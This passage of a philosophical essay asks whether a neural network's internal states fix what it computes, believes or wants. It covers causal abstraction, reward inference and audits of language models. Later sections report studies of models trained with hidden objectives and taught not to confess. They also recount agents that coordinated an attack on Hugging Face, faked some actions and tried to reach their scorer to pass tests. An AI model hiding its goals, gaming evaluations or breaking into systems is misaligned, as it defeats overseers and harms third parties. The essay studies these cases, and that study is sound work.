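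The small network avoids this problem because it can take all 113 of its numbers as input. But the doubled interpretation of the adding box also applies to it. If every symbol stands for twice its usual number on the clock, every sum is still right. Nothing inside the network favours the usual numbering. On a circle where *k* is 2, consecutive numbers are already two steps apart, and different training runs produce different values of *k*.

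The circuits also leave open what counts as an error. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit sums right (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Parasite Features*). It might be adding and occasionally slipping, or it might be correctly computing a function that differs from addition on a few sums. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses the general problem. If a network's workings match an algorithm except on one input, they perfectly match another algorithm with that exception built in. Strictly speaking, then, the network carries out the second algorithm and hasn't made a mistake.

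They suggest two reasons for preferring the first algorithm anyway. It may be simpler and so a better guide to what the network will do next, or the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it. Training corrects wrong answers, so it could supply a standard, as theories of selected function hold. But then the network's history determines what counts as an error, and someone who looked only at its circuits wouldn't find that standard.

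### A network that follows a board game

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to argue that language models have some forms of understanding. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding, the highest level, if it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact circuit that generates them. Their main example of this is the change from memorising sums to calculating them. They note that a network usually becomes simpler inside during such a change.

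Their main example of keeping track of changes is a network that learned the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves from transcripts alone. It almost always succeeded, even on the quarter of possible games that they had withheld from training.

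To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes on its activations, one for each of the 64 squares. A linear probe calculates

*w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the vector of activations, and reports that a property is present if the result is positive. In effect, it looks for a flat surface that separates the activations with the property from those without it. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly. Probes that were themselves small networks did much better, with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent.

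A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations so that, according to the probes, one disc had changed colour. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is much better evidence that the model uses the information to choose its moves.

Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes succeed after all if one looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, but the network's activations are arranged more simply in terms of "mine" and "yours". Beckmann and Queloz have since repeated part of the analysis. Their two-dimensional plot of the directions that the linear probes had found for each square roughly reproduced the grid of the board. They also cite later work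 by Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard as further support.

Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that a clever enough probe can find almost anything. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet someone who knew what to look for could work out their location from its other variables. They reply that the network's encoding of the board is simple, that it mirrors the board's layout, and that changing it changes the network's moves. The last point is the strongest because it concerns how the network uses the information. The first is less secure because whether the encoding counts as simple depends on what kind of probe one allows, as does whether the board is encoded as black and white or as mine and yours.

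They also stress that a network may use sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude shortcuts, even for a single task. If so, the question of which rule it follows may have more than one answer.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network pick out a single explanation. They chose networks small enough that they could list every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and give 1 if either is true.

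Researchers usually explain a network in one of two ways. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each. Others start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where its steps might occur. Using this second approach, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network, all of which passed every test. Altogether they found 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

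Using larger networks didn't help. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. None of these networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. The number of explanations did fall when a network had to learn several functions at once, though only up to four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

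These researchers knew everything about their networks, so a lack of evidence didn't cause the problem. But two explanations don't always conflict. A plane that can fly on either of its two engines may still be using both, and a network with spare parts may likewise contain several circuits that would each be enough to produce its behaviour.

The many interpretations of a single circuit need a different explanation. Suppose that a unit's activation is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. To describe the unit as either on or off, we have to decide whether an activation of 1 counts as on. If it does, the unit computes "or", and if it doesn't, the unit computes "and". At least some of the rival interpretations could arise this way. If so, the problem is that the description allows only two values, and it would be better to say that the unit counts how many inputs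 are 1.

All these explanations also agree that the network computes XOR. They differ over how it does so, which is no reason to suspect that it really computes something else.

### When any network fits any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) contains a more general result about causal abstraction, a theory of what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm. On this theory, a network carries out an algorithm only if the two respond alike when someone interferes with them.

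Suppose an algorithm adds in columns and stores a 1 whenever there is something to carry. To test whether a network does the same, a researcher runs it on 27 + 64, where there is a 1 to carry, and on 18 + 11, where there isn't. She then copies the activations she thinks encode the carry from the second run into the first. If she is right about how the network carries, its answer to 27 + 64 should drop from 91 to 81.

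But a network's activations don't come divided into variables, so she first needs an alignment map, *φ*, which converts the activations into a new set of numbers. She swaps some of these numbers, then converts the result back into activations with *φ*⁻¹. The map must be one-to-one, so that it loses no information, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't otherwise restrict it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if any one-to-one map on a layer's activations is allowed, and the researcher swaps in only values that some actual input would produce, a suitable map exists for every network and every algorithm that together meet five conditions:

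| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Countable inputs** | One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with finite pieces of text. |
| **Distinct activations** | At every layer, different inputs produce different activations. |
| **Reachable outputs** | At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output. |
| **Matching order** | The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's steps. |
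| **Success at the task** | The network gives the right answers for the task that the algorithm solves. |

The map in effect carries out the algorithm itself. Different inputs produce different activations, so a layer's activations always identify the input, and the map can relabel them with the values the algorithm's variables have for that input. Because every output is reachable, the map can also send each swapped combination of values to activations that produce the algorithm's answer for that combination.

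The last condition limits what the theorem shows. A network that adds can't match an algorithm for quaddition, since the two give different answers to 68 + 57. But it can match an algorithm that always gives the correct sum but uses one method of adding when a number is 57 or more and another when it isn't. The circuits seemed to show that nothing in the network responds to such a threshold, but if every map is legitimate, then under some map something in the network does.

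The experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues went even further than the theorem. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm chooses a name by checking the order in which the names occur. With a powerful enough map, it perfectly matched untrained models of every size, with random weights. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less accurately.

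### From permuted cats to permuted activations

Putnam's permutation argument has the same structure. His permutation reassigns what words refer to, and the alignment map relabels activations one for one to fit the algorithm. In both cases, an interpretation that looks absurd passes every test because the choice of mapping is unrestricted.

Putnam's argument changes what the words are about, while the theorem leaves that open and changes which parts of the network count as the algorithm's variables. Lewis replied to Putnam that words must actually stand in a causal relation to things. That reply helps less against the theorem, because the causal relations in the theorem are actual. If someone makes the swap, the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

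Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation if one matches the object's successive states to the computation's. Chalmers and others answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal structure, which includes what they would do in other circumstances. The theorem suggests that the right causal structure isn't enough unless something restricts the maps.

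### Which maps to allow

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't bend it. This restriction makes sense because the attention and MLP steps both begin by multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights, so they can easily use whatever a linear map can find. Linear maps also did better in the Pythia experiments, where they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But not all networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences and recorded each symbol's position by the size of a vector instead of its direction.

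Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also contains a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb. If a researcher then swaps in the combined value from a sentence about a woman, the model switches from "is" to "are", as though it followed the rule that women take plural verbs. The team calls such a combination a parasite feature, and found one for this same rule in a real model, Pythia-1B.

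They also found one when they tested the plausible hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B stores a 1 to carry when it adds. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a feature in layer 20 that raised or lowered the tens digit as the hypothesis predicts. They then removed the two dimensions that contained it. If the model had relied on those dimensions to carry, it should have got many sums wrong, but its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent.

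This doesn't prove that the model never uses the feature, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But it fits Goodfire's account of the same model, in which the circles do the adding and the module doesn't need to carry. Removing a part can count against an explanation that passes the swapping test.

Two 2026 papers reach similar conclusions about what the swapping test can show. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that an algorithm and a network may agree perfectly under interference even if nobody has shown where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that there is generally more than one alignment map between a given network and algorithm.

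Simplicity is another possible restriction. Méloux and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because requiring it never left just one explanation in their experiments, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. Kripke's objection that simplicity only helps people choose between hypotheses about the facts is weaker here. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that learning favours compact solutions, as when a network replaces memorised sums with a general method. If so, a simple algorithm is more likely to be the one that training produced, and simplicity would be evidence about the network, though it would be little help in choosing between the Clock and the Pizza.

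The best test may be whether an explanation works for new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model chooses between them. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to find the variables behind a model's answers. These variables helped predict what the model would do on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

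### A fact or a preference?

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a network carries out every algorithm that some map can match to it. They think these restrictions select a good explanation of the network rather than reveal which algorithm it really carries out. Whether an explanation is good depends partly on what people want to predict or control.

They illustrate this with a task about two pairs of socks, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One system checks each pair and compares the results. Another checks the first pair, then works out the final answer from all four socks at once, without separately recording whether the second pair matches. Yet this can always be calculated from the two things it does record, so the missing step can be recovered with a suitable map. Geiger and colleagues accept that the second system carries out the first system's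 algorithm in this minimal sense, but agree that the algorithm would be a poor explanation of how the second system works.

The choice between explanations is less a matter of taste than this suggests. People may decide to look for an explanation that covers new cases, but their decision doesn't determine whether a particular explanation will. Nobody's interests made the map that worked for familiar names fail for unfamiliar ones, or determine whether Llama can still add correctly after a feature is removed. A sceptic may refuse to call the explanation that passes such tests "the rule that the network follows", but he can't deny that something about the network distinguishes that explanation from the others.

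Several explanations may still fit the results of these tests. Two maps could agree on every input tested so far and differ on an untested one. Researchers can test that input if it is within the network's capacity. Otherwise they can't, and Kripke's point about finite machines still applies.

Even a complete and unique account of the method wouldn't establish what the numbers are. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs have content and ask only what the steps between them represent, so their account can't rule out the doubled interpretation of the 113-hour clock.

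## Do internal states fix a model's goals where behaviour does not?

Engineers often express a goal as a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each situation. An ideal agent acts to get the highest total score. Training usually starts with a reward function and produces behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by trying to recover the reward function from behaviour. Researchers developed it mainly so that machines could learn what people want by watching them, but the same reasoning applies to people watching a machine.

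### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a shelf to a van, and its day ends only when its arms are empty. Under one scoring scheme, it gets 1 point for each parcel it puts in the van. Under another, it gets 1 point for picking a parcel up, nothing for putting it in the van, and −1 for putting it down anywhere else. Every possible day earns the same total under both schemes, so a robot that maximises its total will behave the same way under either.

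There is a general recipe for such pairs. If *R* is the original reward for an action, the new reward is

*R′* = *R* + Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after the action, and Φ gives each situation a number. Here Φ is 1 when the robot is holding a parcel and 0 when it isn't. Over a whole day, the additions and subtractions cancel out.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. One of these is always the function that gives zero reward for everything, because it makes all behaviours equally good. Later work, such as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), sets out which changes to a reward function leave the optimal behaviour the same.

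The ambiguity in the robot's case seems harmless, because the two schemes rank every possible day alike. They look like two records of the same preferences, as with Davidson's interchangeable numbers for plums and pears. Other ambiguities matter more, but further observation can remove them. For example, if every box on the shelf contains a parcel, nobody can tell whether the robot gets points for parcels or for boxes. Adding some empty boxes would help to settle it.

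Some ambiguity may remain even then. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that would all produce the same data, so the data can identify the right group but not the right member of it. Whether this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Someone who only wants to build a second robot that does the same job can use any reward function for which the same behaviour is best.

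### Three chatbots that always praise

So far we have assumed that the robot is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because they were interested in people, who make systematic mistakes. They divided an agent into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

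Suppose a chatbot praises every essay that anyone shows it. At least three accounts fit:

| Agent | Score for praising | Score for criticising | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flatterer** | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| **Contrarian** | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| **Creature of habit** | 0 | 0 | Praises, whatever the scores |

More essays won't help distinguish the three agents. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know what an agent would do in every situation, and all three would do the same thing.

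Many other accounts also fit the same behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, the chatbot's only goal might be world peace, and its planner might turn every goal into praise.

This is a practical problem for anyone trying to help an agent get what it wants. The flatterer would like more essays to praise, while the contrarian would be better off if someone stopped it. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about acting without knowing the right reward function. It shows that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which its choice falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible choice.

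### Why simplicity doesn't help

The natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong accounts:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can run one on the other to get the behaviour. So no account that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
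2. Each account in the table needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The flatterer, for instance, gets 1 point for whatever the chatbot in fact does and 0 for anything else.
3. So these accounts are about as simple as any account could be.
4. A plausible account has to separate what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes, so it is probably more complex.

The argument for step 4 uses examples of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted would have to include the size of the bias in each case. Their behaviour doesn't show this, and different observers would give different answers.

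Step 4 is a conjecture, which they defend only informally. Their measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the plausible account is a single character. But they don't need step 4 to show that simplicity can't distinguish an agent that maximises *R* from one that minimises −*R*. The two accounts differ by only two minus signs, which are short in any reasonable language. Kripke wouldn't let simplicity decide what Jones meant by "plus", but even if we let it count here, it doesn't settle which of these goals the agent has.

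Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting against his own interests.

At least one such assumption seems to be part of what wanting is. On Stalnaker's definition of desire, an agent wants what it is disposed to bring about, given its beliefs. The contrarian always acts to get the lowest score, so it doesn't want a high one. It wants to praise essays, just as the flatterer does, and the table records this with a minus sign. Lewis's principle of Rationalization, which requires an agent's desires to give it good reasons for what it does, also excludes the contrarian.

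The definition helps less when an agent's behaviour serves its goals imperfectly. A chatbot that praises bad essays may want to please students, or it may want to mark fairly but be too easily swayed by a hopeful tone. With the right weakness in its planner, the second explanation fits its behaviour as well as the first.

### Belief and desire together

Even a perfectly rational agent is hard to interpret if nobody knows what it believes. Suppose a coding agent always makes a backup before it edits a file. Here are two accounts of why:

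| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the edit goes wrong** | 20% | 80% |
| **Cost of losing the file** | 10 | 2.5 |
| **Cost of a backup if the edit goes wrong** | 1 | 0.25 |
| **Cost of a backup if it doesn't** | 1 | 4 |
| **Expected cost without a backup** | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 |
| **Expected cost with a backup** | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1 |

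On account A, the agent thinks failure is unlikely but minds it a great deal, while on account B it expects failure and minds it much less. Both accounts give every option the same expected loss, because account B multiplies the chance of failure by 4 and divides every loss in that case by 4. For success, it divides the chance by 4 and multiplies every loss by 4.

Account B is odd because it makes how annoying a backup is depend on whether the edit later fails. Decision theorists usually exclude such accounts by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever else happens. With this and other assumptions, they can prove that an agent's preferences fix its probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, its values. Interpretationists in the tradition of Lewis and Davidson have relied on such theorems.

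Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021) that the existing theorems can't easily show that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what an agent believes and wants. One difficulty is that the theorems start from preferences, which are already attitudes. The backups are only behaviour. Someone has to interpret them before they can count as a preference for safe files over quick edits, but the theorems were supposed to help with that interpretation.

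### What looking inside can settle

These results all concern behaviour, so they don't settle what internal facts could add. Suppose a researcher looks inside the three chatbots. The flatterer has one part that computes a number for each option and another that picks the option with the higher number. The creature of habit has no part that compares praising with criticising. Internal facts can therefore distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that only has a habit, much as they distinguished the adding box from the lookup box.

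Internal states are less useful for separating the flatterer from the contrarian. If a network computes 1 and 0 and picks the larger number, someone can still say that an activation of 1 stands for a score of −1 and that the network picks the lowest score. The causal process is the same on both descriptions. Stalnaker's definition still favours the flatterer, but it already did so without evidence about internal states.

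Examining the coding agent's internal states could help a good deal in choosing between the accounts of its goals. Suppose one state rises when edits have recently failed, and affects both whether the agent makes a backup and what it tells the user about the risk. That state is a good candidate for the agent's estimate of the chance that an edit will fail. If the agent tells the user, when the state is at its usual level, that one edit in five goes wrong, account A is the better one.

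However, nobody designs a language model with separate places for estimates and goals. Several incompatible accounts of a network's workings may pass every test, as happened with the small networks that computed XOR, and these accounts may differ on where the goal is or whether there is one. Goldstein and Levinstein's demand for stable dispositions to act is a further obstacle. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive of the planning that beliefs and desires require, but they don't think it settles the matter.

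### Believed, wanted or merely supposed

A thermostat stores two numbers, 60 and 70, and the heating is on. Someone who finds the numbers without labels can work out which is the reading and which is the setting. If she changes the 60 to 80, the heating goes off. If she changes the 70 to 80, the heating stays on for longer. She could also open a window and see which number changes.

Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar point about people in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both say butter and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote.

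A researcher can find that a concept is active in a network without knowing whether it is part of something the model believes or something it wants. Chalmers also mentions supposition. Someone can suppose that it is raining, just to work out that the match would then be off, without believing that it is raining or wanting it to. A language model has many occasions to do something similar, since people ask it to continue thrillers, play villains and answer "what if" questions.

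Researchers could strengthen a feature to test whether it works like a thermostat's reading or its setting. Suppose a feature in a chatbot is active when a user seems pleased. If strengthening it makes the chatbot more willing to criticise, as though it had already pleased the user, the feature works like a reading. If the chatbot praises more, the feature works like a setting. If the feature matters only while the chatbot is playing a character, it may be part of what the chatbot supposes for that role.

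Changing a feature inside a model could easily produce behaviour that doesn't clearly reflect either a changed belief or a changed goal. When researchers greatly strengthened Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model wrote that it *was* the bridge, which doesn't look much like the effect of changing either one. Strengthening a feature that much may not be a good way to tell a belief from a goal.

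### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can't easily check a method for finding a model's goals, because nobody has an independent list of those goals. They can get round this by training a goal into a model and asking other people to find it.

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that rates the chatbot's answers. Reward models have biases, so they may give high ratings for bad reasons. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, reports an experiment in which one team trained a language model to exploit known biases of this kind and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with methods including behavioural tests, tools for reading internal states and searches of the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and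 Security* (2025) also describes this design.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One failure is weak evidence, but the training data, as a record of how the model acquired its behaviour and internal states, seems to have been more useful than either the behaviour or the states themselves.

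In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing laws on AI or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned from conversations in which a chatbot behaved that way, and others from invented documents reporting that it did. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave four models for each behaviour, 56 in all.

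The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and it usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Chat only** | 35.5% |
| **Many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text** | 58.0% |
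| **Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message** | 53.2% |
| **Many answers that someone else has begun and the model must finish** | 51.6% |
| **Adjusting activations to make the model more honest** | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the network's internal states. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. When the models had received the stronger training, internal tools slightly lowered the investigator's success rate.

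Internal evidence sometimes helped. The investigator identified one model's opposition to AI laws in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 8 with a tool that breaks activations down into features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. But a model that *supported* regulation might well have had the same features active. The investigator used the features to decide what to ask about, and learned the model's attitude from its answers.

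Researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished honest from dishonest answers, and pushed models along it to make them more honest. This did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. These confessions were no more trustworthy than ordinary ones, even though changing the models' internal states had produced them.

### What a planted goal can show

The people who planted the behaviour in these experiments know the answer, so the experiments test how well investigators cope with underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one answer. The experiments can't show whether a model's goals are ever indeterminate, because scoring the investigators requires assuming that one answer is right.

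The answer key also records what the trainers did, which may not be what the model wants. "It flatters users" counts as a correct guess whether the model aims to please people or just has a habit of praising them. A model that exploits the biases of reward models might be pursuing high ratings or might have a separate habit for each bias. If the model began to exploit a new bias as soon as it read about it, that would be good evidence of a goal.

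The problem of belief and desire also arises for the models trained on documents. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4. They then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4. The model may have acquired the goals that the documents describe, or it may instead have acquired beliefs about what PRISM-4 does and be playing the part. If it is playing the part, the investigators found a role that the model had learned, which doesn't establish what the model would do outside that role.

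Some of the best tools may work by getting a model to reproduce its training material. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it wrote messages from users who said they worked for Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour. A goal that nobody planted might not come from any such material. It could develop as a side effect of rewards given for something else throughout training.

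Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a network, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. A method that finds planted behaviours may therefore still miss diffuse ones, which makes failure on these tests more informative than success. Their investigator knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses. If a method misses a planted behaviour under those conditions, then finding nothing in an ordinary model is weak evidence that nothing is there.

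### Is written reasoning a view of the inside?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is output that the network produces a token at a time, like the final answer, so doubts about what a chatbot's words mean apply to it too. People often treat it as showing what is going on inside the model, and Chalmers considers it among the methods that might contribute to a log of a model's attitudes.

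A model's written reasoning differs from most output because it helps produce what comes next. The network takes in its own earlier text as it continues, so a sentence in the reasoning can affect what the model does. This gives the sentence some of the causal role that a representationalist looks for in a belief or desire. However, the network also computes a great deal that it never writes down. Those unwritten steps could determine an action, and the model could then produce a respectable reason for it, as people sometimes do.

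Researchers can test whether a model's stated goal affects what it writes next by changing the statement and letting the model continue. Suppose a chatbot writes that it wants the user's approval and then praises an essay. If it still praises the essay after someone changes "approval" to "accuracy", the original sentence probably didn't cause the praise. That sentence could still have been true, because a single internal state might have caused both it and the praise. Researchers would have to examine the model's activations to find out whether there was such a state.

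### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tries to explain why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relying largely on the agents' written reasoning.

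Each agent's task was to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

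To reach this conclusion, METR had AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **A solution, or records of other attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Opportunistic exploration** | 44 |
| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
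| **Resetting the target software** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels. When asked for each agent's main motive, the analysts chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it had no time to check the labels carefully. The analysts and a few of the attackers ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

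Other evidence supports METR's conclusion without relying on the labels. The agents could already generate the flags, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them.

The agents' belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI wasn't checking how they had obtained the flags, so they could have just submitted them. It makes much more sense to explain their actions by a desire to pass and a mistaken belief about how to do so than by a desire to study scorers for its own sake. An observer who saw only their actions, and assumed they knew that OpenAI wasn't checking, might choose the second explanation. The agents' written reasoning supports the first, and so does their having read the paper describing the test.

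It is harder to say why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. They may have wanted to help, or they may have been following orders from agents that had taken charge. Some thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early, so they may have had nothing to lose. One of these, with much of its budget left, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent dropped a similar experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high, which suggests that this agent put its own result first.

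Experiments could decide between many of these explanations. Researchers could run the agents again with the scorer's code freely available and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. They could take an agent that still expected to pass and give it the chance to sacrifice itself for the others. They could also suppress whatever internal states represented the scorer while an agent was deciding whether to join. METR could not run these experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. The records were also not entirely reliable, since about 7 per cent of them contained actions that the agents had faked, though METR found only small and obvious tests.

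Even these experiments might not reveal a single main motive. Suppose the chance to learn about the scorer would have been enough on its own to make an agent join the attack, and so would the chance to find solutions. There may then be no fact about which was its main reason, just as there may be no fact about whether a man went to the pub for the beer or the football. But learning about the scorer and finding solutions were both ways of passing the test, so the agent could still definitely have wanted to pass.

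## If scepticism reaches a model's internal states, does it reach human minds too?

The arguments for indeterminacy don't depend on what an agent is made of, so the man in the pub and the agents that attacked Hugging Face raise the same puzzle about motives. Kripke's sceptic relies on the fact that Jones has done only finitely many sums, would die before she finished others, and sometimes gets them wrong. Putnam relies on the fact that we can change what symbols stand for without changing any sentence's truth value. Since these facts apply to brains as well as networks, anyone who uses them to show that a network's states have no determinate content must explain why a brain's states are different.

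### From networks to brains

The parity argument is short:

1. Kripke's or Putnam's argument shows that a network's internal states have no determinate content.
2. That argument relies only on features that brains share.
3. So it shows the same about people's thoughts, unless people have something else that fixes content.

Most people are more certain that they can think about addition than they are of any philosophical argument, so they will conclude either that the sceptic's argument fails for networks too or that people have something networks lack.

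Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, discusses a device much simpler than either, which he takes from Edward Stabler. A wire carries electrical pulses, so the number that come out equals the number that go in. It seems to compute the function *f*(*x*) = *x*. But suppose that it melts after the 57th pulse. Everything it ever did also fits

Bent(*x*) = *x*, if *x* is less than 58

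Bent(*x*) = 0, otherwise.

Stabler answered that the wire would have carried a 58th pulse if it had kept working normally. Boghossian concluded that what counts as working normally depends partly on the designer's intentions, as Kripke had said of the calculator with the slipping gear.

In one respect, a brain is harder to defend against the sceptic than a network. Engineers wanted the network to give correct answers, although training produced its circuits. A brain has no designer, and Jones's own intentions can't determine what counts as correct for her brain, because their content is part of what needs explaining.

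C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested in 1998 that Jones might be ready to treat all numbers in the same way, even though she can take in only some of them. Perhaps one part of her brain adds and another part limits how long the numbers can be. Boghossian replies that the adding part is also finite and will eventually wear out, and something still has to make it a part that adds, rather than one that adds only up to a certain point and then does something else. The addition module that Goodfire found in Llama 3.1 8B raises the same question.

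### Can anyone state the sceptic's conclusion?

A sceptic could accept the parity argument and say that nobody's words or thoughts mean anything. Boghossian argues that this claim undermines itself:

1. Suppose that every sentence that says what something means is false.
2. Then no sentence means anything.
3. But a sentence has to mean something in order to be false. A row of random letters isn't false.
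4. So the sentences in step 1 can't be false after all.

The sceptic might say instead that sentences about meaning don't state facts, and so are neither true nor false, like "Hooray!" But whether "Snow is white" is true depends partly on what it means. If there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true, including the sceptic's own. Wright suspected that this position must be unstable. Boghossian wasn't sure that this alone was a problem, since the sceptic could say merely that people may properly assert his claim.

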